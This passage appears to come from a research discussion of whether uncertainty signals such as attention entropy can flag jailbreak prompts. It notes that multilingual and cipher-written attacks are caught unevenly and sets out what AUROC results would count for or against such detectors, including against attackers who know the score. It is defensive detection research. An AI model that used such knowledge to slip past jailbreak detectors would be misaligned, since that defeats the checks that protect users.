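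The labels also differ in what they measure. In Dang and colleagues' comparison of six uncertainty signals, a prompt counted as a jailbreak if it came from a jailbreak collection, whether or not the model's answer was unsafe. Different signals detected different collections early. Attention entropy detected many multilingual attacks early on two of the models, while the standardized change in attention entropy from the prompt rose fastest on attacks written in cipher. This suggests that each signal responded at least partly to the format of particular attacks.

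The strongest evidence that an indicator works would be an AUROC well above 0.5 on matched pairs, in the same direction on several models that weren't used to set up the test. The indicator would also have to help a good content classifier catch clearly more harmful requests at the same false-positive rate, including requests from attackers who know about the score. Even a gain of a few percentage points could be worthwhile, since calculating entropy takes so little compute.

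An AUROC close to 0.5 on several hundred matched pairs would be strong evidence against the indicator. So would an effect that reversed direction from one model to another, or one that disappeared once the researchers accounted for length or wording. The indicator might still work for narrower uses, such as detecting machine-written suffixes, but those need their own tests with harmless requests of similar perplexity and format.

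An indicator applied to whole models would gain support if it were better than general test scores at predicting which new models would pass a hacking test. If it predicted no better than the models' release dates, it would be useless as a measure of danger.
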